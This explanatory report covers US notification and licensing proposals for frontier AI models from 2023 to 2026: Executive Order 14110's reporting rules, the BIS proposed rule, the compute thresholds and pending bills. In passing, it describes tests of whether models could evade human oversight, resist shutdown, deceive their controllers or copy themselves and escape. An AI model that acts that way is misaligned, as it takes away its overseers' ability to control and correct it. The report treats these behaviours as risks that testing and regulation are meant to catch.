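# Notification Requirements for Foundation Models and the Path to Licensing High-Risk AI in the United States

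## What are notification and licensing, and why were they proposed for AI?

In October 2023, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required companies to tell the US government when they trained very large AI models and to share the results of their safety tests. This is a notification requirement, which means a company must inform the government about an activity but does not need its permission. A license is permission that a company must get before it acts, such as the license an energy company needs before it builds a nuclear power plant. The order did not require licenses. But senators and some leading AI companies had spent much of that year proposing them for the most advanced models, and both supporters and critics of the order asked whether reporting would lead to licensing.

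President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the question stayed open. In June 2026, the Commerce Department briefly required one AI company, Anthropic, to hold an export license for its newest models. By early December 2026, a bill was pending in Congress that would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model.

### Basic terms

The debate concerns foundation models. A foundation model is a large AI model that is trained on broad data, such as billions of pages of text, and can be adapted to many tasks. Developers once built a separate model for each task, such as translating between two languages, and trained it on labeled examples of that task. Microsoft's *Governing AI*, a policy blueprint from May 2023, gives GPT-4, which OpenAI had released two months earlier, as an example of a foundation model. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at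 or near the most advanced capabilities of its time.

Regulators have trouble predicting which of these models will be dangerous. In *Response to OSTP “National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence Request for Information”*, Fist, Depp and Withers (2023) of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, observed that some abilities appear suddenly as developers make models larger, and that nobody could reliably predict from a model's design whether it would have a given dangerous ability. They considered using training compute instead, which is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Developers can calculate it from their plans before training begins, and in the past more compute has generally meant broader abilities. But better algorithms let developers reach the same abilities with less compute, so dangerous models can in time fall below any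 fixed threshold. The 2023 order set its compute threshold for reporting at 10^26 operations for most models.

Training produces the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, and copying them is no harder than copying any other large file. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Fist and colleagues explained that a regulator can do little after that point because a downloaded model is hard to track and a user can, with a small amount of further training, bring out dangerous abilities that the original did not show. This is a main reason for having government checks before release.

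Such a check usually relies on red-teaming, which is structured testing for a model's dangerous abilities and flaws. The practice comes from cybersecurity, where testers attack a system to find its weak points. In early 2023 the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, tested whether GPT-4 and Anthropic's model Claude could evade human oversight and become hard to shut down, and concluded that neither was capable enough. Microsoft cited those tests but acknowledged that developers had sometimes learned the full extent of a model's abilities only after users tried it.

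### Five levels of oversight

A government can exert several degrees of control over such models. These differ in who has to act, who bears the burden of proof, and what happens if the government does nothing.

| Level | Who must act | Who bears the burden of proof | If the government stays silent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No duty | Nobody | Nobody before release; afterward, anyone who sues over a harm | The company trains and releases the model |
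| Notification | The company, which files a report | The company, but only for the accuracy of its report | The company goes ahead |
| Mandatory testing | The company, which runs the tests or admits outside testers | The company, which must show that it met the testing rules | The company goes ahead once it has met them |
| Government power to block | The government, which must issue an order | Usually the government, which must show legal grounds for the block | The company goes ahead |
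| Approval before release | The company, which must apply, and then the government, which must decide | The company, which must show that the model is safe enough | The company has to wait |

In the summer of 2023 a US company could train and release a frontier model without any special duty to the government. Voluntary promises do not create such a duty. In September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX signed a safety accord with the White House, and in December they agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. The pledges remain voluntary, and there is no deadline for the auditors to finish, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). A company that missed the hiring deadline would not be breaking any law.

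The 2023 order is the standard example of notification. A company above the threshold had to report its training activities and red-teaming results but could continue without waiting for a reply.

US car safety rules are a clear example of mandatory testing. Carmakers must certify that each new car meets federal safety standards, which in practice means crash-testing the design, but no agency approves the car before it goes on sale. A testing rule for AI becomes an approval rule if an AI model has to pass and officials decide whether it has passed.

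If the government has the power to block models, a company can still release its model unless the government intervenes. Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would grant this power in September 2026. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the draft combined it with a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm.

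The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff presented in early December 2026, would prohibit the release of an advanced model by default, until the company obtained approval. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, call it a full licensing regime and contrast it with two House proposals, the FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act, which would let the government block dangerous models. Bills tend to combine different levels of regulation. Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would test models inside the companies, the models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could stop a release.

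A power to block releases and a duty to obtain approval can both keep a model off the market, but they have different effects when an agency is understaffed or undecided. If officials have only a power to block, their delay lets a dangerous model out, whereas under an approval requirement the same delay holds back safe models too. Officials also cannot block a model they do not know about, so a law that grants a blocking power will normally need a reporting or testing duty as well.

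The table describes what the law requires, but practice can differ. A company that fears being blocked may wait for officials to signal consent even though no law explicitly requires it to. This is de facto licensing, and under it a lack of response from officials can have the same effect as a refusal.

### What a license can cover

The word "license" is ambiguous until one knows which activity needs the permission. Four activities come up in the AI debate.

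A license to train applies earliest, before the model exists. It could prevent anyone from creating, leaking or stealing a dangerous model, but the regulator would have to base its decision on little more than the company's plans, its security and the expected training compute. With a license to release, which applies after training, the regulator can use results from red-teaming the finished model. But by then the weights exist, and the company may already be using the model internally.

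A license to operate a large computing cluster applies to the data center, regardless of who owns the model. Microsoft proposed such a license in 2023, alongside licenses for training and deployment. Operators would have to meet cybersecurity and physical security standards, and developers would have to run their most capable models in licensed facilities. Microsoft borrowed the "Know Your Customer" principle from banking, under which banks verify their clients' identities and watch for suspicious activity. One option was for data centers to report any use of computing power that looked like a large training run. Microsoft is one of the largest data-center operators, so it has a commercial interest in the design, although its blueprint allowed other companies to qualify.

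An export license concerns who receives the model. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an is-informed letter, which immediately imposes an export license requirement on a single company. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the requirement covered access by any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic responded by switching off its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for everyone (Kahn, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, 2026). An export rule can therefore also stop domestic use if a company cannot separate its foreign users from the rest.

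### How licensing entered the debate in 2023

The idea reached a wide public on May 16, 2023, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. In Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing, Senator Lindsey Graham compares AI with nuclear power, noting that nobody can build a reactor without a license from a federal commission. He asks whether AI tools should need a license too, and Altman agrees that they should.

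When Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for specific reforms, Altman called for a new agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and take licenses away from developers that broke safety standards. Models would have to pass specific tests before deployment, including one for whether a model could copy itself and escape onto outside computers. Independent experts would audit the results. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher who testified beside him, asked for a safety review like the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) review of new drugs, plus an agency that could recall a model after release. Christina Montgomery of IBM wanted rules for particular uses of AI and saw no need for a new agency, though when Graham pressed her, she conceded that some tools should "potentially" require a license.

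Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, had built the supercomputer used to train GPT-4, and it endorsed Altman's call nine days later. Under its blueprint, a developer seeking a license might have to give advance notice of large training runs, assess the risks, test the model with internal and external experts, and pass several checkpoints. Notification was one condition of a license in this plan, but the October order later made it a separate duty. Microsoft admitted that compute was an imperfect way to decide which models to cover, but suggested starting with a compute threshold and soon replacing it with one based on capabilities.

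Objections followed within weeks, and Axios collected several of them in July 2023. IBM told the White House that licensing would be "an enormous obstacle" for an industry in which many companies contribute to one product, and both IBM and Google preferred to rely on existing agencies. Ben Brooks of Stability AI, which published open models, argued that regulators first had to know what they were measuring, and he worried about a threshold that only a handful of firms could meet. Paul Barrett of New York University doubted the large companies' enthusiasm and expected them to find fault with every specific bill.

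Altman's position later changed. At another Senate hearing in May 2025, he asked for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down," and Fortune (2025) called this testimony "worlds away" from his first. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, also described a marked shift in posture among some industry leaders. The 2023 testimony is therefore good evidence of how licensing entered the debate, but not of what OpenAI would support later.

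In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, turned the idea into a legislative outline. The text from Blumenthal's office covers companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition. These companies would register with an independent oversight body, which could audit them. To hold a license, they would have to maintain programs for managing risk, testing models before deployment, governing data and reporting incidents.

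It is unclear how strict this would have been. The outline mentions both registering and licensing but does not state whether the body could refuse a company that had its programs in place. *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework*, from the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that supported the plan, interprets it as requiring companies to apply for and receive a license. Hawley had told Axios in July that he had in mind something closer to disclosure, with some guardrails, because a heavy regime would favor the largest corporations. The license he described would have been closer to notification than to the FDA-style review that Marcus wanted.

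Congress passed none of these plans. The executive order that Biden signed on October 30, 2023, also addressed very large models and used a compute threshold, but it did not require a license. Most of the order addressed federal agencies, and AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, classifies it in the entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* as applying primarily to the government. The reporting rule was one of the parts that bound private companies. They had to tell the government what they were building and what their tests had found, but they could still decide whether to release their models.

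### Main events, 2023 to 2026

- **May 16, 2023:** Altman asks the Senate for an agency that licenses advanced AI.
- **May 25, 2023:** Microsoft publishes its licensing blueprint.
- **September 2023:** Blumenthal and Hawley release their framework.
- **October 30, 2023:** Biden signs Executive Order 14110, with its notification requirement.
- **September 2024:** The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposes a rule for regular reporting.
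- **January 20, 2025:** Trump revokes the order.
- **June 2, 2026:** Trump signs Executive Order 14409, which provides for voluntary model reviews and, as Tech Policy Press reported, rules out mandatory licensing.
- **June 4, 2026:** Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan have a bipartisan draft bill, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).
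- **June 12, 2026:** The Commerce Department imposes the export license requirement on Anthropic.
- **June 26, 2026:** The department exempts listed recipients of Mythos 5, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).
- **June 30, 2026:** It withdraws the requirement, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).
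- **August 2026:** The White House finalizes a voluntary testing framework without publishing it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.
- **September 2026:** Six companies sign the White House accord, and Senate negotiators draft a bill with a power to block.
- **December 3, 2026:** The White House publishes the six companies' deadlines for hiring auditors and setting up safety controls.
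- **Early December 2026:** The MONITOR Act, the SAFE AI Act draft and a revised FRONTIER Act are before Congress.

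## What did the 2023 executive order make companies report, and why?

Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110, the White House's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), contains the reporting duties, which take up about two of the order's 36 pages in the Federal Register. They covered developers of very large models, owners of very large computing clusters and, under a separate legal authority, cloud companies with foreign customers. The order listed what each group had to report but left the procedure to the Commerce Department. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, had proposed a procedure for the developers and cluster owners but had not finalized it when Trump revoked the order.

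### Which models the order covered

Section 3(k) of the order defines a "dual-use foundation model" by five features. Like any foundation model, it learns from broad data and applies to a wide range of contexts. It generally uses self-supervision, which means it learns from raw material, for instance by predicting the next word of a text, rather than from examples that people have labeled. It has at least tens of billions of parameters, or weights. It also performs at a high level on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, national economic security, or public health or safety, or someone could easily modify it to do so.

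The order gives three examples of such tasks: making it much easier for non-experts to build or acquire chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; finding and exploiting software flaws automatically across a wide range of targets; and evading human control through deception. A model counts even if its developer has added safeguards against these uses. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) explained why in the think tank's annotated edition of the order. A few hundred dollars of further training can remove the safeguards from a foundation model that may have cost tens of millions of dollars to train.

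Companies had to start reporting when they planned a model, before anyone could test it for dangerous abilities. Section 4.2(b) therefore required the Commerce Department to define which models were covered by technical conditions, and it provided interim conditions. The main interim threshold was 10^26 operations, with a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained primarily on biological sequence data, such as DNA. According to Scharre, officials chose the higher threshold to cover future models but not existing ones.

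In practice, whether a company had to report depended on whether its model exceeded the compute threshold, not on how capable the model was or whether the company considered it dangerous. The lower threshold also fits the definition in section 3(k) poorly. Tim Fist, also of CNAS, noted that it was aimed at narrow models built for biology. Such models may lack the wide range of uses that the definition requires.

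### What developers had to report

Section 4.2(a) required companies to report on three subjects, one of which was training. They had to report any ongoing or planned work to train, develop or produce a dual-use foundation model, including the physical and cybersecurity measures that protected the training process from tampering.

Companies also had to report who owned the model's weights, who possessed them, and how the company protected them. The owner and the possessor can be different companies, for example when a developer keeps its weights in another company's data center.

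The last subject is red-teaming. Companies had to report how their models performed in relevant tests and what they had done to make them safer. The tests were to follow guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency, which had 270 days to write it. Until then, companies had to include the results of any tests they had conducted on four topics:

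- whether the model made it easier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use biological weapons
- whether it could discover software vulnerabilities and develop ways to exploit them
- whether it could use software or tools to influence real or virtual events
- whether it could copy or spread itself

The order required companies to report their tests but did not require them to run any. A company that had never tested whether its model could help with biological weapons would have had no results to send. In CNAS (2023), a collection of reactions from the day of the order, Scharre predicted that the reports and NIST's standards would together ensure rigorous testing before release. The order's text supports something closer to Fist's weaker claim in the same collection, that the measures would "at minimum incentivize companies to move in a safer direction." The order did not forbid empty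 reports, but a company might not want to send one to the government.

### Computing clusters and foreign cloud customers

Any individual, company or other organization that acquired, developed or possessed a large enough computing cluster had to report the cluster's existence, location and computing power, even if it never trained a large model. The interim definition covered machines in a single data center, connected by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical maximum speed of 10^20 operations per second.

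At its theoretical maximum, such a cluster would perform 10^26 operations, the reporting threshold for models, in 10^6 seconds, or about 12 days. Real training runs reach only part of that speed. Fist assumed 30%, which raises the time to about 39 days, and estimated that the cluster would contain around 50,000 of the best AI chips of 2023. Officials would thus have learned from cluster reports who could train a reportable model within weeks. A developer with half as many chips would not have had to report its cluster, but it could still have trained the same model in about 77 days and would then have had to report the model.

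Section 4.2(c) told the Commerce Department to propose regulations requiring US cloud providers to report any foreign person who used their computers for a large training run. Foreign companies that resold US cloud services would send the same information to the US provider, which would pass it on to the department. Under section 4.2(d), resellers would also have to verify their customers' identities and keep records such as names, addresses, means of payment and IP addresses. If a reseller did not report, the US provider would have to stop it from reselling the provider's services. This is the only prohibition in section 4.2, which would not have blocked any model.

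US firms had at least 70% of the cloud market, according to Fist, so these reports could have revealed much of the large-scale training done abroad. But Fist also found that a foreign developer could avoid a report by training a model for longer on a smaller cluster. The interim test for foreign customers required both a model above 10^26 operations and a cluster above 10^20 operations per second, while a US developer had to report any model above the compute threshold, regardless of the cluster it used.

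The cloud rules also relied on a different law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, according to a White House (2023) letter to the Speaker of the House. That law gives the president powers over foreign transactions during a declared national emergency. The Commerce Department proposed the rules on January 29, 2024, according to the National Law Review. The rules originated under presidents of both parties, since the proposal also implemented an order that Trump had signed on January 19, 2021, as the software trade group BSA (2024) noted in its comments.

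### How the proposed rule would have worked

BIS published its proposed rule for developers and cluster owners in the Federal Register (2024) on September 11, 2024. BIS relied on the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defense. The DPA allows the president to obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise," including for studies of whether US industry can support the national defense. BIS already used this power to survey other industries, and it proposed adding AI to its survey regulations. Critics such as Representative Jay Obernolte and the Mercatus Center, a research center, disputed that the DPA allowed this.

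The rule covered US citizens and permanent residents, organizations formed under US law (including their foreign branches), and anyone located in the United States. Universities and research centers counted as companies. Anyone covered would have to notify BIS if they conducted a training run above the compute threshold, acquired a large cluster, or planned to do either within six months. BIS kept the order's main threshold for models but proposed several changes to the other conditions.

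| Condition | Executive order, 2023 | Proposed rule, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| General models | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
| Models trained primarily on biological sequences | More than 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Speed of the cluster | 10^20 operations per second | More than 10^20 operations per second, "without sparsity" |
| Speed of the network | Over 100 gigabits per second | Over 300 gigabits per second |
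| Location of the machines | In a single data center | No such condition |

BIS specified "without sparsity" because it did not want owners to use the higher speed that chipmakers often advertise, which assumes the chip can skip calculations involving zeros. Requiring a faster network would have excluded some clusters, while dropping the single-data-center condition could have added others, such as machines spread over neighboring buildings.

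Companies had to email BIS by April 15, July 15, October 15 and January 15, listing the reportable activities they planned for the next six months. BIS would then send detailed questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them. If an answer was incomplete, the company had 14 days to complete it. If BIS wanted something clarified, the company had seven days but could ask for more time. A company with nothing new to report still had to confirm this every quarter, until it had done so seven times in a row.

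BIS's questions had to address the order's three subjects. The proposed rule added a fourth: other information about the safety and reliability of the models, or about activities or risks that raised national security concerns. The rule's introduction attributes all four to the order, but section 4.2(a) of the order contains only three. The fourth would have let BIS ask about almost anything related to safety without amending the rule.

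BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies, all well-resourced technology companies, exceeded the thresholds for models or clusters. It also estimated that "all or virtually all models in use" were still below the compute threshold, and that reporting would take a total of 5,000 hours a year, or about 333 hours for each of 15 companies.

### One company's year under the rule

Suppose the rule had taken effect at the start of 2025, and an imaginary US developer, Northlight, was planning its next model. In February, Northlight decides to open a cluster of 60,000 chips in June and to begin a training run of 2 × 10^26 operations on August 1. Each chip can perform 2 × 10^15 operations per second, so the cluster has a theoretical maximum of 1.2 × 10^20 operations per second. Northlight has to report both the cluster and the training run.

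Northlight emails BIS on April 15. BIS sends its questions on April 22, and Northlight answers by May 22, describing the planned run, the security of the data center and who will hold the weights. It has no red-team results because there is no model to test yet. On May 29, BIS tells Northlight that its account of weight security is incomplete, and Northlight sends a fuller one by June 12.

None of this delays the project. The cluster opens in June, Northlight sends its next notification on July 15, and training begins on August 1. At 30% of the cluster's maximum speed, the run takes about 64 days and ends in early October. Northlight's testers then find that the model gives beginners useful help with one step in producing a pathogen. The company adds safeguards and decides they are good enough.

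Northlight sends its quarterly notification on October 15. BIS asks for the red-team results on October 20, which makes them due on November 19. Northlight releases the model to the public on November 10, nine days before BIS must receive the results, and has still followed every part of the rule. The gap could have been longer, since the rule set no deadline for BIS to send its questions.

Earlier results would not have let BIS intervene either. Its staff could ask more questions if they found Northlight's safeguards inadequate, but neither the order's reporting provisions nor the proposed rule let the government stop a model. Scharre wrote in 2023 that the order did not address what would happen if the government judged a company's safety measures inadequate.

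Northlight trains no other large model, and it confirms this every quarter from January 2026 to July 2027. Its duties probably end then, although it still runs the 60,000-chip cluster, and the rule did not make clear whether a company had to keep reporting a cluster that BIS already knew about.

### What commenters wanted changed

That uncertainty was one of the complaints BIS received during the comment period, which ended on October 11, 2024. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *CTEC Comments AI Models Computing Commerce Final* (2024) asked whether companies had to report the same cluster again each quarter. CCIA (2024), a trade association of computer and internet companies, proposed that companies only confirm that the cluster was still operating. CCIA also wanted a list of activities that did not count as training, because the rule defined training as any process by which a model learns from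 data using computing power.

Industry groups mainly complained about the workload. SIIA (2024), which represents nearly 400 software and information companies, joined CCIA and the Chamber in arguing that BIS's estimate of 333 hours a year was too low. The Chamber said a report would need input from the teams that run the computers, build the models, test them, forecast customer demand and handle legal questions. It asked for annual reports, while SIIA and CCIA would have accepted reports twice a year. CCIA also wanted 60 days instead of 30 to answer questions. None of the groups published its own estimate, so it is hard to judge how far off BIS was.

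Several AI safety organizations thought that quarterly reports could come too late. IAPS's *Response to BIS RFC on Establishment of Reporting Requirements* warned that BIS might miss sudden breakthroughs and recommended reports outside the regular schedule. MIRI's *Response to BIS AI Reporting Requirements RFC* (2024) also asked for reports on significant unexpected developments, and suggested matching the routine schedule to the usual length of a large training run. A rule requiring event-triggered reports could have required Northlight to report its pathogen finding in October, before the release. Such reports would also fit industry's request for fewer routine ones, since most quarters would bring no such finding.

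IAPS also proposed a voluntary channel for individual employees and outsiders to report. Chaudhry (2024), in *BIS Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements*, made a similar request on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, and also asked for a chip registry to track large collections of computing hardware. These proposals addressed a weakness of the rule, since BIS would depend on what each company chose to disclose about itself.

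Industry and safety groups agreed that the reports needed better protection. BIS would have collected the locations of the largest clusters and descriptions of how companies guarded their weights, and it planned to receive notifications by ordinary email. The trade groups SIIA and CCIA asked for a safer method of submission, and the testing organization METR called for end-to-end encryption. The DPA already barred officials from publishing the information unless the president found that withholding it would harm the national defense, but the trade groups also wanted an explicit exemption from public records requests.

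METR's *Response to proposed rule by the Bureau of Industry and Security* (2024) supported the rule but found two problems in its drafting. The order's four red-teaming topics appeared in the introduction to the rule but not in the binding text, so METR asked BIS to add them. The rule also called for companies to describe what they had done to "improve performance" on red-team tests. But a high score on some tests means the model is better at helping someone build a weapon, so METR suggested writing "improve safety" instead.

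Open-source developers posed a different difficulty. The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Proposed Rule* (2024) pointed out that informal groups, sometimes spread over several countries, may build an open model together, and that it can be unclear who owns or possesses its weights. Few such groups were likely to be affected soon, however, because they would have needed enormous computing power to reach the threshold.

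### What the reports were for

According to the order, the reports were meant to "ensure and verify the continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI," including for national defense and the protection of critical infrastructure. The Federal Register text of the proposed rule explains at much greater length why the Defense Department's suppliers and the government needed the information.

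Makers of military equipment, signals intelligence devices and cybersecurity software were already using AI, and BIS expected them to need dual-use foundation models to keep up with other countries. One purpose of the reports was to find out how many US companies were building such models, or had the hardware to do so, in case the government needed to encourage more development. BIS also wanted to know whether the models were reliable enough for military use, where an accident could kill someone, and whether hostile actors could disable or manipulate them.

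BIS also worried that foreign adversaries or non-state actors might use the models to develop weapons. The government would use red-team results to identify dangerous abilities, so that it could invest in defenses or ensure that safeguards against theft and misuse were in place. This purpose is closest to the public debate about AI safety, and officials emphasized it more in statements outside the rule. In January 2024, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said that companies would share their safety data "so we can review it," according to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *OpenAI and Other Tech Giants Will Have to Warn the US Government*. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) quotes another official, Thea Rozman Kendler, describing "a system to identify capabilities emerging at the frontier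 of AI research."

Ben Buchanan, a White House adviser on AI, went further, telling the Associated Press in early 2024 that the government wanted to know that AI systems were safe before their release and that companies had to meet that bar. But the reporting rule did not define how safe a model had to be, and as Northlight's case shows, it did not guarantee that officials would see the results before the public saw the model.

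Outside analysts suggested other uses. The law firm Winston & Strawn observed in *Commerce Prepares for an AI Warfare Future with Quarterly Reports* (2024) that the reports would give the government advance notice of activities whose export it might want to restrict. Another law firm, Wilson Sonsini, suggested in *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers* that the reports might guide government funding of models. IAPS wanted BIS to sort safety information and pass it to other agencies. The reports could also have helped the government build expertise, a benefit Caleb Withers of CNAS saw in the order's testing provisions. Officials who regularly read companies' test results would have learned which tests were informative and what a normal result looked like.

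Each kind of report was suited to some of these purposes and had its own limits.

| Report | Purposes it could serve | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Training plans and security | Defense planning, notice that a more capable model is coming, preparation of export controls | A plan reveals little about what the model will be able to do |
| Ownership and protection of weights | Preventing theft, judging which models are secure enough for defense use | Companies describe their own security, and the rule provided for no inspections |
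| Red-team results | Warning of dangerous abilities, checking reliability, building government expertise | Companies report only tests they have run, possibly after release |
| Large clusters | Defense planning, showing who could train a very large model | The owner does not have to say what each customer runs on the cluster |
| Foreign cloud customers | Warning of large-scale training by foreign developers | A developer can avoid a report by using a smaller cluster for longer |

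The reports served defense planning best, because planners need a regular overview of the industry and can tolerate a delay of some weeks. Early warning of dangerous abilities depends much more on timing and on the quality of the tests, and the rule did not control either very well. The provisions on model weights fall in between, because a company that has to describe its security to BIS may well improve it first, but BIS would have had to take the description largely on trust.

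### What the government collected before the revocation

BIS required companies to report before the rule was finished. On January 26, 2024, two days before the order's 90-day deadline, it sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning potential dual-use foundation models. Three days later, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden’s Landmark Executive Order* (2024) stated that the government had used the DPA to compel these reports. BIS later called the survey a pilot, and the proposed rule would have replaced it with regular reporting.

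SIIA's comments indicate some of what the survey asked. The association wanted BIS to rethink questions about performance benchmarks, a "pause" in development or deployment, and outside evaluators. It argued that evaluators usually cannot determine whether a model is suitable for deployment. BIS therefore seems to have asked companies how they made release decisions, even though it had no authority over those decisions.

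By October 30, 2024, companies had told the Commerce Department about their red-team results, their plans to train powerful models and their large clusters, according to the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024). The fact sheet does not name the companies, count them or describe any findings. BIS had estimated a month earlier that virtually no model in use exceeded the threshold, so some of the red-team results may have concerned smaller models. There is no public evidence that a report led officials to discover a danger or change a policy, but the DPA kept the answers confidential, so this might have happened without becoming public.

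The same fact sheet describes separate government testing of new models before deployment. The US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, did this testing under voluntary agreements with two leading developers. The reporting requirement did not give the institute access to any model.

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, before BIS had finished its rule. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) still listed the rule as a proposal in November 2024. No final version of the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) proposal had appeared by February 2026, so companies never had to file a quarterly report. The Center for AI Policy's *Comment on BIS Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024) had urged Congress to authorize the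 reports explicitly. A statute would have survived the change of president, but Congress had not passed one.

The revocation did not remove every legal basis for such reports. Besides Biden's order, the proposed rule cited the DPA and a 2012 executive order that delegated powers under the act to the Commerce Department. BIS kept its general power to survey industry but lost the instruction to use it for AI. Another Biden administration rule, issued in January 2025, also used a compute threshold and restricted exports of advanced chips and model weights, as Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* explains. Under that rule, developers of models above the threshold faced limits on exporting the weights, not just a duty to report.

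## Why was the threshold 10^26 operations, and did it identify the right models?

The 2023 reporting rule and the January 2025 export rule both used training compute to decide which models they covered. This measure was convenient for regulators but less reliable for identifying the most capable models. By late 2026, at least one leading developer had advanced the state of the art with models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

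### Why regulators count operations

A developer planning a model knows roughly how large it will be and how much data it will learn from, which largely determine the training compute. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that no better measure was available for identifying potentially dangerous models that early. Compute tends to rise with a model's abilities, outsiders can in principle verify it, and a developer who cuts it to avoid regulation will usually end up with a weaker model.

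Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power behind AI models, calls training compute "a useful proxy" for capabilities because models trained with more compute have generally scored higher on benchmarks, standard sets of test tasks. Individual models can still do much better or worse than their compute would suggest.

Compute is also expensive, so a high threshold exempts small developers, and no one would cross it by accident. Suppose that a chip can perform 2 × 10^15 operations per second and that training uses 40% of this speed. A run of 10^26 operations then takes about 35 million chip-hours, which costs about $70 million at an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour.

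### How to calculate training compute

Engineers estimate the training compute of most language models with a short formula:

C = 6ND

Here C is the number of operations, D is the number of tokens (words and word fragments) in the training data, and N is the number of active parameters, the weights the model uses to process each token. Processing a token takes about two operations per active parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, for a total of about six.

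Training a model with one trillion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × 10^12 × 15 × 10^12 operations, or 9 × 10^25, which is just under the order's threshold. Training the same model on 20 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10^26 operations, which is just over it.

A cluster at the order's reporting threshold could perform 10^26 operations in about 12 days at full speed. At 40% of that speed, it would need 29 days, and the run on 20 trillion tokens would take about 35 days.

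Counting only active weights makes a large difference because many developers divide a model's weights into groups and have the model use only a few groups for each token. A model with one trillion weights, of which 50 billion are active at a time, needs 6 × 10^24 operations to train on 20 trillion tokens. That is a twentieth of what the model in the previous example needs, although both have the same number of weights.

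### How the thresholds compared with existing models

The order did not explain why it used 10^26. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, which was among the most capable models when Biden signed the order. The threshold was almost five times that amount. This fits Scharre's account that officials wanted to cover future models and leave out existing ones. It also suggests that they based the number on the state of the industry, since nobody had shown that models become dangerous at 10^26 operations.

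The order set a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained on DNA or protein sequences because they are much smaller than general models. As late as mid-2025, Epoch AI had found no publicly disclosed biology model trained with even 10^25 operations, so the general threshold would have covered no known biology model. A model with 20 billion parameters trained on one trillion tokens of sequence data would exceed the lower threshold, using 1.2 × 10^23 operations.

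The two thresholds left a gap because the lower one applied only to models trained *primarily* on biological sequences. A general model that used 9 × 10^25 operations and drew a tenth of its training data from biological sequences would have used about 9 × 10^24 operations on those sequences. That is 90 times the biological threshold, yet the model's developer would not have had to report it.

The European Union's AI Act uses a general threshold of 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American one, to identify models that pose "systemic risks."

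### Which models crossed the line

Epoch AI searched for every publicly disclosed model above the EU's threshold and had found 33 as of mid-2025. Only two had estimates above 10^26 operations.

| Model | Release | Estimated operations | How firm is the estimate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | Low precision, from training hardware and duration |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | High precision, from parameters and data |
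| Grok 3 (xAI) | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | High precision, from hardware, training time and company statements |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | February 2025 | 6.4 × 10^25 | Low precision |
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10^26 | Speculative; probably between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 |

Grok 3, from Elon Musk's company xAI, is the only model on the list that was clearly trained with more than 10^26 operations. It came out four weeks after Trump revoked the order, so no model on the list above that threshold was released while the order was in force. But the reporting duty also covered planned and ongoing training, so xAI would probably have had to report Grok 3 during development.

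Claude Opus 4 could be above or below the threshold. When developers publish too little about a model, Epoch AI often estimates its training compute from benchmark scores. It tested this method on models whose compute was known and found that the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch AI gave no figure for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and o3, which work through a problem at length before answering, because with that extra work, scores no longer track training compute in the usual way.

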